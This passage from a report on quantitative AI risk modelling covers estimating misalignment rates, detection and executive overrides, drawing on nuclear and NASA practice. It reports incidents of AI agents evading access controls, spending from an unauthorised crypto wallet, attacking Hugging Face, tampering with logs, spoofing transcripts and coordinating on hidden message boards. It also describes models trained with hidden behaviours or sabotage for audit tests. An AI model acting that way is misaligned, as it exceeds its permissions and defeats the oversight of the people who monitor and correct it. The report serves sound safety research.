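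This is worth trying, but individual changes will be hard to classify. For example, Anthropic made its rule more permissive by lengthening the interval between evaluations, but it did so to avoid rushed tests. Rival companies also release models so often that almost any change will come soon after a competitor's release. Researchers would need to compare many changes and decide what counts as new safety information before looking at the dates.

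The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also fit both accounts. They could show that the companies correct themselves, or they could reflect a brief burst of attention like the one that followed each accident in the NASA simulation. The length of the companies' evaluations after another ten releases without an incident would be better evidence than anything they did in the weeks after one.

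## Where would the numbers come from?

The worked model has five main inputs: how often candidates are misaligned, how much time testers get, who does the testing, how likely they are to detect a serious problem, and how often executives override a warning. All the values so far are invented. Paté-Cornell lists five sources of real values: records of the system itself, data from similar systems, tests, engineering or social science models, and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for instance, had no earlier plants to learn from, but they could use experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.

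For most of the inputs, a developer's own records would be the best source, but little of this material is public.

| Input | Public | Probably in company records | Apparently unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment (q) | Individual cases of misbehaviour | Test results for every candidate, including those never released | How many candidates had a serious problem that nobody found |
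| Test time | Days of access for some outside evaluators | Launch plans and logs of when each test ran | What testers would have found with more days |
| Evaluation staffing | Reorganisations and departures | Headcounts, hours and backlogs of warnings | How much one more evaluator would find |
| Detection probability (d) | Problems that came to light late | Results of tests on models with deliberate faults | Detection of faults unlike any that staff have planted |
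| Chance of an override (o) | Almost nothing | Recommendations to executives and their decisions | Warnings that staff softened before the decision |

Working out q requires knowing d as well as the number of failed evaluations. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates fail and there are no false alarms. If the tests detect every misaligned model, q is 10%, but if they detect only half, q is 20%. Even a company with perfect evaluation records would have to learn d some other way.

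One way to get the numbers is to plant faults. A developer can train a model to have a hidden bad tendency and see whether testers who don't know what it is can find it. Paté-Cornell warns that test data are only as good as the test is realistic. For example, engineers who shake a scale model of a building to see whether it would survive an earthquake have to reproduce realistic seismic waves. The same concern applies to planted faults, because they may be easier to find than faults that arose by accident.

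Another way is to have two teams examine the same model separately. If the first team finds 6 of the 10 problems that the second team finds, that suggests the first team finds about 60% of all problems. This estimate is too high if both teams overlook the same kinds of problem.

Test time should be the easiest input to record, since managers already keep calendars and computers log when each test runs. Staffing is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI (2023) announced a Preparedness team in the first version of its safety framework, and the press reported in 2026 that the company had disbanded it. But an analyst needs to know how many hours people spent on each evaluation, and can't infer that from whether the team existed.

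Overrides are the least visible. If executives always conclude that the risk is acceptable before going ahead despite a warning, their company can truthfully report that it has never had an override. To count overrides, someone has to record the evaluators' recommendation before the executives decide.

### Forty-four incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluator METR, covers 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

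| Source of the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

The catalogue partly measures how openly companies report misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Thirteen of Anthropic's 21 cases concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a company that published nothing would not appear in the table. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that cheated, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

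METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, because no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to end up in the catalogue.

System cards are similarly limited as a source for q because they describe models that the company chose to release, usually after engineers have tried to fix the problems they found. An analyst would also need to know about the candidates that the company retrained or abandoned.

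### Cases without a denominator

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six cases. It had published 19 by mid-October, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website after getting around its access controls. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it.

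These reports are detailed, but most lack a denominator, the number of times the behaviour could have occurred. In one of the first six cases, a model in training left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent, according to Forlini's earlier article, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. That count would be alarming if it came from a thousand training episodes, but might be only a curiosity if it came from a billion.

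A denominator can also have the wrong unit. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitoring system that reviews tens of millions of interactions with the company's internal coding agents. If it found 30 serious cases in 30 million interactions, the rate would be one per million interactions, but q is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned. All 30 cases could come from one bad model or from 10 models that nearly always behave well. In the second case, someone would have to decide whether such a rare tendency counts as serious misalignment.

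The months in which incidents occurred can mislead too. Most of the 19 happened in May or June. The four that OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. A chart drawn in October would therefore show many incidents in spring and few in autumn, even if the autumn incidents had just not been discovered yet. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so later months could show more incidents even if its models improve.

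A company's figures also depend on where it looks for misbehaviour. OpenAI has used AI judges to examine past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour, so searching them is an efficient way to find violations. But if they make up 5% of all conversations, they contain only about 10% of those with violations. Anthropic (2026) likewise describes what its researchers found when they deliberately looked for misbehaviour under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

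### One incident or seven hundred?

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented because outsiders investigated it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

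The investigators found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. An analyst could count this as 1, 700 or 1,200 incidents. For estimating q, 1 is probably the closest, because OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident mainly to a single model, a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

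The incident happened during testing, so it was not a misaligned deployment under the definitions used here. It is evidence that training can produce a misaligned model and that OpenAI's safeguards were too weak to contain one, but it provides no evidence about how executives respond to a warning before a release.

The records were also unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, describes agents trying to tamper with logs and notes that OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. Nuclear engineers may have to work with incomplete maintenance logs, but they don't usually have to consider whether the equipment they are assessing wrote or altered those logs.

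### When the definition changes

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

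The framework that followed covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A count of OpenAI's published incidents will therefore jump in September 2026, whether or not its models got worse. Because the framework is voluntary, the count could fall again if the company disclosed less.

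Other people's databases may use broader definitions. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), for the reported end of the Preparedness team, on the grounds that losing dedicated oversight could plausibly lead to future incidents. Tracking this may be sensible, but an analyst who added up the entries would count a possible cause of accidents along with the accidents.

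### What developers have to report

Legal duties could make disclosure less selective. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

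- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

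The last item matters most for misalignment because it doesn't require an injury. But the developer has to judge whether the risk is materially higher, and many of OpenAI's 19 cases might not qualify. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. OpenAI didn't discover the 26 June cryptocurrency payment until September.

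Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These could eventually be a good source on models the public never sees, but the law exempts them from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. That would show how many incidents developers reported, but not how many models they evaluated.

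Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the kind of harm, such as a cybersecurity breach or a death. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit cleanly into either the security breach or the serious harm category.

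Incident reports under either law would help an analyst estimate how often something goes badly wrong. They would help much less with the other inputs, because neither law requires these reports to include how long the testers had or what they advised.

### Reading a nuclear plant's paperwork

Nuclear researchers have also had to estimate organisational factors without clean data. In *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*, Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate the probability that a nuclear plant trained its staff poorly. They started with published work and then added the plant's own reports.

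They first drew a diagram of what affects the quality of training, such as the instructors' performance and the design of the programme. For each arrow in the diagram, they collected at least three passages from academic papers, industry procedures or regulations. An analyst gave each passage three scores between 0 and 1, for the credibility of the source, the strength of the influence the passage described, and the analyst's familiarity with the subject. The analyst chose from a verbal scale adapted from climate science, on which "likely" means 0.66 to 0.9 and counts as 0.78.

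An arrow's strength is the average of the strengths from individual passages, with each passage weighted by its credibility times the analyst's familiarity. For example, three passages gave strengths of 0.78, 0.78 and 0.995 for the arrow from analysing the tasks in a job to assessing what trainees can already do, and the weighted average was 0.86. Where several arrows met, Pence and colleagues combined them with noisy-OR, a rule that assumes each cause works independently. If one cause would produce an effect with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, both together produce it with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They calculated a 0.0296 probability of poor training from the whole diagram.

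For the second estimate, they searched a year of the plant's problem reports, about 15,000, for keywords from the diagram. They counted how often the words appeared separately and together, and used these frequencies in place of the analyst's scores. The probability of poor training came out at 0.00023, almost 130 times lower than in the first estimate. A Bayesian calculation that treated the two estimates as independent and equally reliable gave a distribution with a median of 0.0039.

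That median deserves little confidence. The researchers set the size of the measurement error by assuming bounds of 0.005 and 0.1, and the estimate from the plant's reports is far below the lower bound. The two methods also seem to measure different things: one relies on an analyst's judgment of what good training requires, and the other on how often staff blamed training when something went wrong. Pence and colleagues say the numbers are only for demonstration.

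Their proposed correction for biased reports may be more useful than the estimate. It converts a share of reports into a share of tasks:

share of tasks affected = (share of reports that blame the cause) × (reports per task) × (true cases per identified case).

Suppose staff at an AI developer file one problem report per 50 evaluation tasks and attribute 2% of the reported problems to a rushed evaluation, but identify only a quarter of the cases in which haste contributed. Haste then contributed to problems in 0.02 × 0.02 × 4, or 0.16%, of tasks. The first two numbers come from the developer's files. To estimate the third, someone has to investigate a sample of problems thoroughly and see how often the original reports failed to mention haste.

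An analyst can also estimate which factor would help most if perfected. In the version based on published work, perfect programme design would reduce the probability of poor training by 27%, perfect procedures and facilities by 26%, and perfect instructors by 22%. The ranking depends on the analyst's scores, so it is better for deciding what to investigate next than what to fund.

### 1,482 passages about cause and effect

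*LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors* (Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh, 2026) used a language model for much of the reading. The UCLA researchers defined 19 organisational factors, such as leadership and training, and 38 causal links between them. GPT-5-mini then read 266 publications on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and other safety-critical fields. For each link it found, it had to copy the supporting passage and explain how that passage supported the link.

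Of the 1,538 passages the model returned, 1,482 (96.4%) were labeled with one of the 38 links. It found at least one passage for every link. The most common link, with 116 passages, was from the exchange of information to how people frame and carry out decisions. The link from training to knowledge and abilities was second, with 106.

The 96.4% measures only whether the model used labels from the list. Cheng and colleagues did not check all the passages, and some didn't support their label. For example, a human reviewer rejected the model's use of a sentence about a faster research process as evidence that an organisation's policies affect its decisions. The researchers had also chosen the 38 links in advance, so finding some support for each is weak evidence that the list is complete.

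A link with 116 passages is not necessarily stronger than one with 20, because several publications may repeat the same original study and researchers may write most about what is easiest to see. Cheng and colleagues warn against using the counts as probabilities. They have since extended the method to extract how a particular state of one factor, such as inadequate training, affects another factor. This is closer to what a risk model needs.

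An AI developer could use either method, but there are far fewer studies of how AI companies evaluate their models than of how nuclear plants or airlines operate. The developer's own documents would be more informative. A language model could search launch reviews, messages and incident reports for tests that staff dropped and the reasons they gave. It would still miss pressure that nobody wrote about, and staff who knew it was reading their messages might write less.

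### Experts and questions with known answers

When records are insufficient, an analyst can ask experts. Paté-Cornell recommends consulting several and asking each only about subjects they have experience with. For example, an evaluator can probably say which tests the team would drop if it had one week less, but may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance that the company will release a misaligned model.

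Experts will disagree, and the way the analyst combines their answers can affect the estimate more than the choice of experts. If three experts put the chance of an override at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7%, mostly because of the highest answer. The geometric mean, which averages their orders of magnitude, is 1%. Paté-Cornell suggests weighting experts by their credibility, or bringing them together to explain their evidence and reasoning.

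The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure experts' credibility. Besides the questions the analyst cares about, experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, they give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the truth about twice.

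Suppose one expert's ranges miss the true value twice and another's miss it 9 times, though both experts give sensible medians. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance. The score could be about 0.97 for the first expert and 0.0009 for the second. The analyst multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about a thousand times the weight of the second.

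The method needs good questions with known answers, which are hard to find here. Nobody knows how many released models were seriously misaligned, so experts can't practise on that. They could forecast new models' scores on public tests, but someone good at this may be poor at judging how often testers miss deception. Questions about past evaluations would be more relevant, such as how many of ten planted faults a team found in two weeks, or what share of last quarter's warnings turned out to be right. But the companies have those answers, and the employees who know the subject best may already know them.

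The best-informed experts also have a stake in the result. An employee with shares may underestimate the risk of an override, and a critic who left over safety may overestimate it. Testing experts on questions with known answers would reveal general overconfidence, but an expert could answer those carefully and still skew the estimate that affects a launch.

### Why longer tests can look dangerous

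Even if a developer published its test times and its misaligned releases, comparing them could make longer tests look less effective than they are, because the most worrying models may get the longest tests. This is confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

The numbers in the next table are all invented. Among models that cause little worry, 5% are misaligned, compared with 30% of those that cause a lot. A short test detects half of the misaligned models and a long one detects 80%, and executives never override a warning.

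| Staff's worry before testing | Test | Candidates | Misaligned releases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
| Low | Long | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| High | Short | 200 | 30 | 15.0% |
| High | Long | 1,800 | 108 | 6.0% |

Of the 2,000 models with short tests, 75 are misaligned releases (3.8%), compared with 110 of the 2,000 with long tests (5.5%). The long test cuts the rate by more than half among both low-worry and high-worry models, but a journalist with only the totals could report that longer testing was useless or harmful. If each test had covered equal numbers of the two groups, the rates would have been 8.8% with short tests and 3.5% with long ones.

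The correction is easy but requires a record of how worried the staff were. Someone has to make that record before anyone chooses the length of the test, because people who have just spent six weeks testing a model may wrongly remember having been worried from the start.

The pauses of 2026 raise the same problem. In an interview quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In a dataset of AI models, the delayed ones would therefore tend to be the misaligned ones.

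Longer tests can also increase the number of recorded incidents by giving testers more time to find them. A company that doubled its test time and then reported twice as many problems may have made its releases much safer. An analyst has to separate problems testers found before a release from those that appeared afterwards.

### What to record for every release

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, as The Decoder reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that reports based on public information leave out useful but sensitive evidence, such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. Both proposals focus on incidents, but to estimate the inputs of a risk model, a company would also have to record the evaluations that were not followed by an incident.

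A minimal data set could have one entry for every candidate that reaches a safety evaluation, whether or not the company releases it.

| What to record | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|
| The candidate, its training method and whether the release would be internal or public | The total number of candidates |
| Staff's estimate of the chance of misalignment, written before testing | q, and the correction for confounding |
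| The planned release date and every change to it | Schedule pressure |
| Planned and actual hours for each test, with reasons for any cuts | How often testers shorten evaluations |
| Hours worked by people and by AI agents, the agents' model, and unread warnings at the end | The effect of staffing |
| The date of each serious finding, the hours of work behind it and the definition in use | The benefit of more test time |
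| Results on planted faults | d |
| The evaluators' recommendation, what reached the executives, and their decision with reasons | Lost warnings and o |
| Serious problems found after release, with dates of occurrence and discovery, and how much use the company monitored | Misses |

Much of this data probably already exists in calendars, test logs and meeting minutes, so the main work would be putting it in one place and keeping the definitions stable. When a definition changes, the company could classify a sample of old cases under both versions to see how much of any rise or fall came from the new wording.

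Publishing every entry would expose commercial secrets and possibly security flaws. An outside body could hold the full records and publish totals, as aviation authorities do with some incident reports. Cotra would go further and have outside investigators publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, because otherwise readers have to trust the investigators' judgement as well as the company's. Even complete records would cover only a few releases a year at each company, so totals from several developers would be much more useful than one company's.

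The record could also change what people do. Executives who know an outsider will count overrides may ask evaluators to call a warning an "observation", or to write it down only after the meeting. Evaluators could make this harder by filing their recommendation with the outside body before showing it to the executives.

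## How could the model be tested?

Better records would also let an analyst validate a risk model, which means checking its structure and numbers against evidence not used to build it. The anaesthesia team's model matched the recorded accident rate, but that doesn't count as validation because the team had adjusted its estimates to fit the rate.

An analyst can test the worked model's structure, probabilities and final risk estimate separately. The structure is right if the arrows are in the right places and none is missing. A probability, such as the 70% chance that testers on a tight schedule shorten an evaluation, is right if it is close to the true value. The final risk estimate is right if the company releases misaligned models at about the predicted rate.

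In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) divided the testing in roughly this way for models of nuclear operators' mistakes. Levine compared the models' structure with accounts of real events such as Three Mile Island, their probabilities with records from German power plants, and their final predictions with crews' performance in a simulator.

### Why the final risk is out of reach

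Suppose a developer releases 30 models and never learns that any of them was misaligned. If each release independently had a probability p of being misaligned, the chance that all 30 were aligned would be (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so an analyst could say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 10% per release. If half of misaligned releases are never discovered, the limit rises to 19%. Showing that the risk is below 3% would take 99 releases without a misaligned model, even if the developer discovered every misaligned model it released.

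Comparing two policies takes even more data. To tell a probability p₁ from a probability p₂, a researcher needs roughly this many cases in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a difference half as large requires about four times as many cases. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the policies are equally risky (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (the power).

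In the worked model, the chance of a misaligned release is 3.0% without pressure and 5.6% with both pressures. Detecting this difference would take about 940 candidates in each group, based on the unrounded values. Five companies that each evaluated six candidates a year would need 63 years to fill both groups, and someone would have to find out which of the released models were misaligned. If only half of the misaligned releases were discovered, the study would need about 1,930 candidates in each group.

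### Testing one link at a time

The same formula gives much smaller numbers for the individual links.

| What to compare | Values in the worked model | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened evaluations on a normal and a tight schedule | 20% and 70% | 12 evaluations |
| Detection by a shortened and a full evaluation | 50% and 80% | 36 misaligned models |
| Overrides under a weak and a strong incentive | 5% and 25% | 47 warnings |
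| Misaligned releases without pressure and with both pressures | 3.0% and 5.6% | 940 candidates |

Shortened evaluations are the easiest to study because they are common and leave a trace in the test logs. Suppose testers shorten 2 of 12 evaluations on a normal schedule and 8 of 12 on a tight one. Approximate formulas are unreliable for groups this small, but an exact test gives a 3.6% chance of a gap at least this large if the schedule made no difference, which is below the 5% threshold. If testers had shortened 3 on the normal schedule, the chance would be 10%, and the result would not be significant. Even if the true rates were 2 in 12 and 8 in 12, an exact test with 12 evaluations in each group would detect the difference only about 61% of the time. The study would need about 18 in each group to reach 80%.

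The evaluations also have to be independent. If 12 evaluations come from three launches, four from each, one hurried manager may have caused four of the cuts. With a correlation of 0.5 between evaluations for the same launch, the 12 would give about as much information as 5 independent ones. A researcher should therefore collect evaluations from many launches, preferably at several companies.

### What the shuttle's record could settle

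NASA's managers once put the chance of a fatal shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* compares these estimates with the shuttle's final record of 133 successful missions and two fatal failures. The chance of two or more failures in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100. NASA's own risk analyses after Challenger also gave roughly 1 in 100.

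Two failures in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk per flight between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19. The record therefore rules out the managers' number, but it can't settle disagreements between estimates within that range.

The shuttle's risk also changed over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the shuttle's latest probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk at earlier milestones. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after accidents and redesigns. By the end it was almost ten times lower.

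On this reconstruction, the risk on the first flight was 1 in 12. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that just before Challenger's last flight the real risk was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have shown at the time. Most of the gap came from dangers that the Challenger and Columbia accidents later revealed. The reconstruction is itself the output of a model, and it implies some luck, because at a risk of 1 in 12 per flight the shuttle would have had only a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely.

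Similar gaps appear elsewhere. The world's commercial reactors had three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted. Benjamin and colleagues divide early rockets' initial risk from all causes by their initial risk from known causes. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, 3 for the American Atlas and 1 for the Delta. The Soviet engineers worked under extreme time pressure and Atlas's engineers under moderately strong pressure, while Delta's improved an existing rocket. Three rocket families are too few to establish a cause, but schedule pressure may make a risk estimate too low as well as making the system more dangerous.

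In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely offer another reason why new rockets fail more often than predicted. Analysts typically model a mature rocket, many of whose faults have already been exposed by tests and flights. AI developers replace their models so often that most releases may be more like a rocket's early flights.

In the worked model, 10% of candidates are misaligned, so worse tests or more overrides could raise the risk from 3.0% to at most 10%. Multiplying the 3.0% by five to allow for unknown dangers would give 15%, which is possible only if misalignment is more common than the analyst assumed.

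### A good total from the wrong causes

A prediction can also be close for the wrong reasons. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) scores rocket programmes on twelve mostly human causes of failure, such as insufficient testing, compressed schedules and poor communication. It converts the total score into a probability using 21 failures among 359 launches.

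Williams and colleagues tried the method on a version of the Centaur, an upper stage that carries a satellite on the last part of its journey. Working in retrospect from its design reviews and a book on the Centaur's history, they calculated a 4.46% chance of failure. It actually failed once in 15 attempts, or 6.67%. The total was reasonable, but most of the problems they had scored highly did not cause the failure, and most of those that did had scored low. A manager who relied on the prediction would therefore have worked on the wrong problems. The researchers attributed the mismatch to a change of organisations, since the Air Force and Lockheed Martin had taken over from NASA and General Dynamics by then.

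Even the agreement on the total was weak evidence. One failure in 15 attempts is compatible with any risk from 0.2% to 32%, and the method can't produce an estimate above 5.85%, the failure rate in its own data, so almost any score would have seemed to fit. Williams and colleagues accept that there will never be enough space launches to verify such an estimate.

### Nuclear crews in a simulator

Nuclear researchers can test individual links more directly, because many crews can face the same emergency in a simulator. Predicting operators' mistakes is called human reliability analysis (HRA). Earlier studies mostly compared HRA methods with one another, but an international study tested them against data. Boring, Forester and colleagues consider this the study's most notable difference from earlier comparisons.

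The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 licensed crews dealt with leaks and losses of cooling water at a simulator in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. The staff who assessed the crews didn't see the predictions, and the group that reviewed the predictions didn't learn how the crews had done until the review was finished.

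All 14 crews identified and isolated a leaking steam generator in the easy version of one emergency, but 7 did not in the hard version, in which some radiation gauges had failed. The analysts all had the same detailed description, but their predictions for the same task varied widely. Some were far too optimistic about the hardest tasks, and many ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method was consistently more cautious than the others.

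Some analysts identified the right difficulties but hardly adjusted their numbers for them. The same could happen at an AI developer, where an analyst might interview testers, correctly conclude that deadlines are a serious problem, and still underestimate their effect.

Every crew that started emergency cooling too late to keep the steam generators from drying out still started it before the core was damaged. Most of the analysts were too pessimistic about this, because they assumed that a crew that had failed at one step would be more likely to fail at the next. New information can help people recover from a mistake, so an analyst shouldn't simply assume that testers who miss a fault once will keep missing it.

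A smaller American study had four crews. According to Levine, all four failed the hardest task and three failed another, although some methods had given failure probabilities of 1% or 3% for such tasks. For a routine task, the analysts' estimates differed by a factor of nearly 10,000. Levine's model predicted failure rates of 81% and 87% for the two hard tasks, and all its predictions fell within the statistical bounds. But those bounds were wide, because four successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, by the same calculation as for the 30 releases.

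### Experiments for an AI developer

Developers can measure how well their safety testers detect misalignment by giving them models with planted flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. Auditing success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviours. Models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, and better training against disclosure made models harder to audit. A developer that used only the easier models would therefore overestimate its detection probability.

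Anthropic has run a test closer to its usual pre-release check. It trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor with automated help examined all five in a lightweight version of the company's alignment audit, without knowing which were which. Without the harmless models, an auditor could get a perfect score by condemning every model. Three saboteurs are too few to estimate the detection probability well, since finding all three would show with 95% confidence only that it is above 37%. Anthropic also hadn't trained these models to hide their sabotage.

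To measure the effect of evaluation time, a developer could take 72 models with planted flaws and randomly give half of them a full evaluation and half a shortened one. The random split would keep staff from distorting the comparison by choosing longer tests for the models that worried them most.

The worked model is built on the assumption that a tight schedule affects detection only when testers shorten the evaluation. To test this, the developer could also keep the hours the same and tell half of the teams, again at random, that a launch is days away. If those teams found fewer flaws, as the studies of hurried programmers suggest they might, the model would need an arrow directly from the schedule to detection.

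An experiment could randomly extend the evaluations of real release candidates, since randomly shortening them would be hard to defend. After the planned evaluation, developers could give half of the candidates, chosen by lottery, two more weeks of testing before release. Any serious problem found in those weeks is one they would have missed on the normal schedule.

Overrides are harder to study, because it would be unsafe to give executives a dangerous model to see whether they release it. A company could instead hold mock release meetings in which managers read an ambiguous warning and some are told that a rival is about to launch. This could show whether competition affects their decisions. But the managers would know that no money was at stake and might be more cautious than usual, so the exercise would probably underestimate how often they override real warnings.

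Analysts could also record forecasts before each release and deposit them with an outside body. They might estimate the chance that testers will shorten the evaluation, or that a serious problem will be discovered within 90 days. They could grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If testers shorten 7 of 10 evaluations, an analyst who forecast 70% each time scores 0.21 and one who forecast 20% scores 0.46.

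Grading forecasts of misaligned releases this way would not help much. If the true risk is 3.0%, an analyst who forecasts 5.6% would score only about 0.0007 worse, on average, than one who forecasts 3.0%.

Finally, a developer could give two separate teams the same documents and have each build its own model. Where the answers differ, the teams can trace the disagreement to an assumption and decide whether it is worth testing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on which measures help most may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. If one team expects longer tests to cut the risk by half and the other by a tenth, but both rank longer tests above a change in bonuses, a manager has some reason to choose longer tests. Such agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both teams may have read the same mistaken papers, and the simulator study shows that analysts can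 get rankings wrong too.

### What the experts left open

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who considered validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modeling. Nobody can show that a model predicts catastrophes correctly until some have happened, and the purpose of the model is to help prevent them.

The workshop identified several partial checks. One is a sensitivity analysis, since an error in an input matters less if changing that input hardly changes the answer. Another is to calculate Shapley values, which measure each input's average contribution to a result over all the orders in which an analyst could change the inputs. In the earlier example where a strong incentive also tightened schedules, the schedules accounted for 33% or 41% of the increase in risk depending on the order, so their Shapley value is 37%. If the ranking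 of inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent, though it could still be wrong.

Randomised trials can check one component of a risk model at a time. Developers already run trials to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and they could compare the results with the risk model's predictions before using those results to update it. The participants also recommended listing every assumption, with the evidence for it and the analyst's confidence in it. They did not agree on how often to update a model, but most thought that important new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system, should trigger an update even if none is scheduled.

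They left open how much validation is enough to justify using a model and how detailed the model should be. A more detailed model has more inputs, and so more pairs of inputs that could be correlated. Five inputs make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. The small worked model has seven inputs and therefore 21 possible correlations, none of which it includes.

### Is an unvalidated number better than none?

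Some participants feared that a detailed model built on poor data would give a false sense of accuracy. Some NASA safety staff similarly thought that Williams and colleagues' scores implied a precision that did not exist. A board that mistook the worked model's 3.0% for a measurement might approve a release that it would have questioned if it had simply been told that the tests were weak. Cotra thinks that AI companies' current claims about risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that more evidence is the most urgent need.

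NASA's experience shows what can happen without numerical risk estimates. According to Jones, a risk analysis put the Apollo programme's chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such figures "could do irreparable harm" and ended the analyses. Apollo's success then seemed to prove that NASA didn't need such analyses, and Jones argues that the shuttle's designers later accepted a high and unknown risk.

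The Apollo forecast looks far too pessimistic in hindsight, perhaps partly because the warning helped lower the risk. Jones credits awareness of the danger with making the engineers more careful. Similarly, if a model predicts a high risk and an AI developer responds by doubling its testing time, the absence of a misaligned release won't show that the prediction was mistaken.

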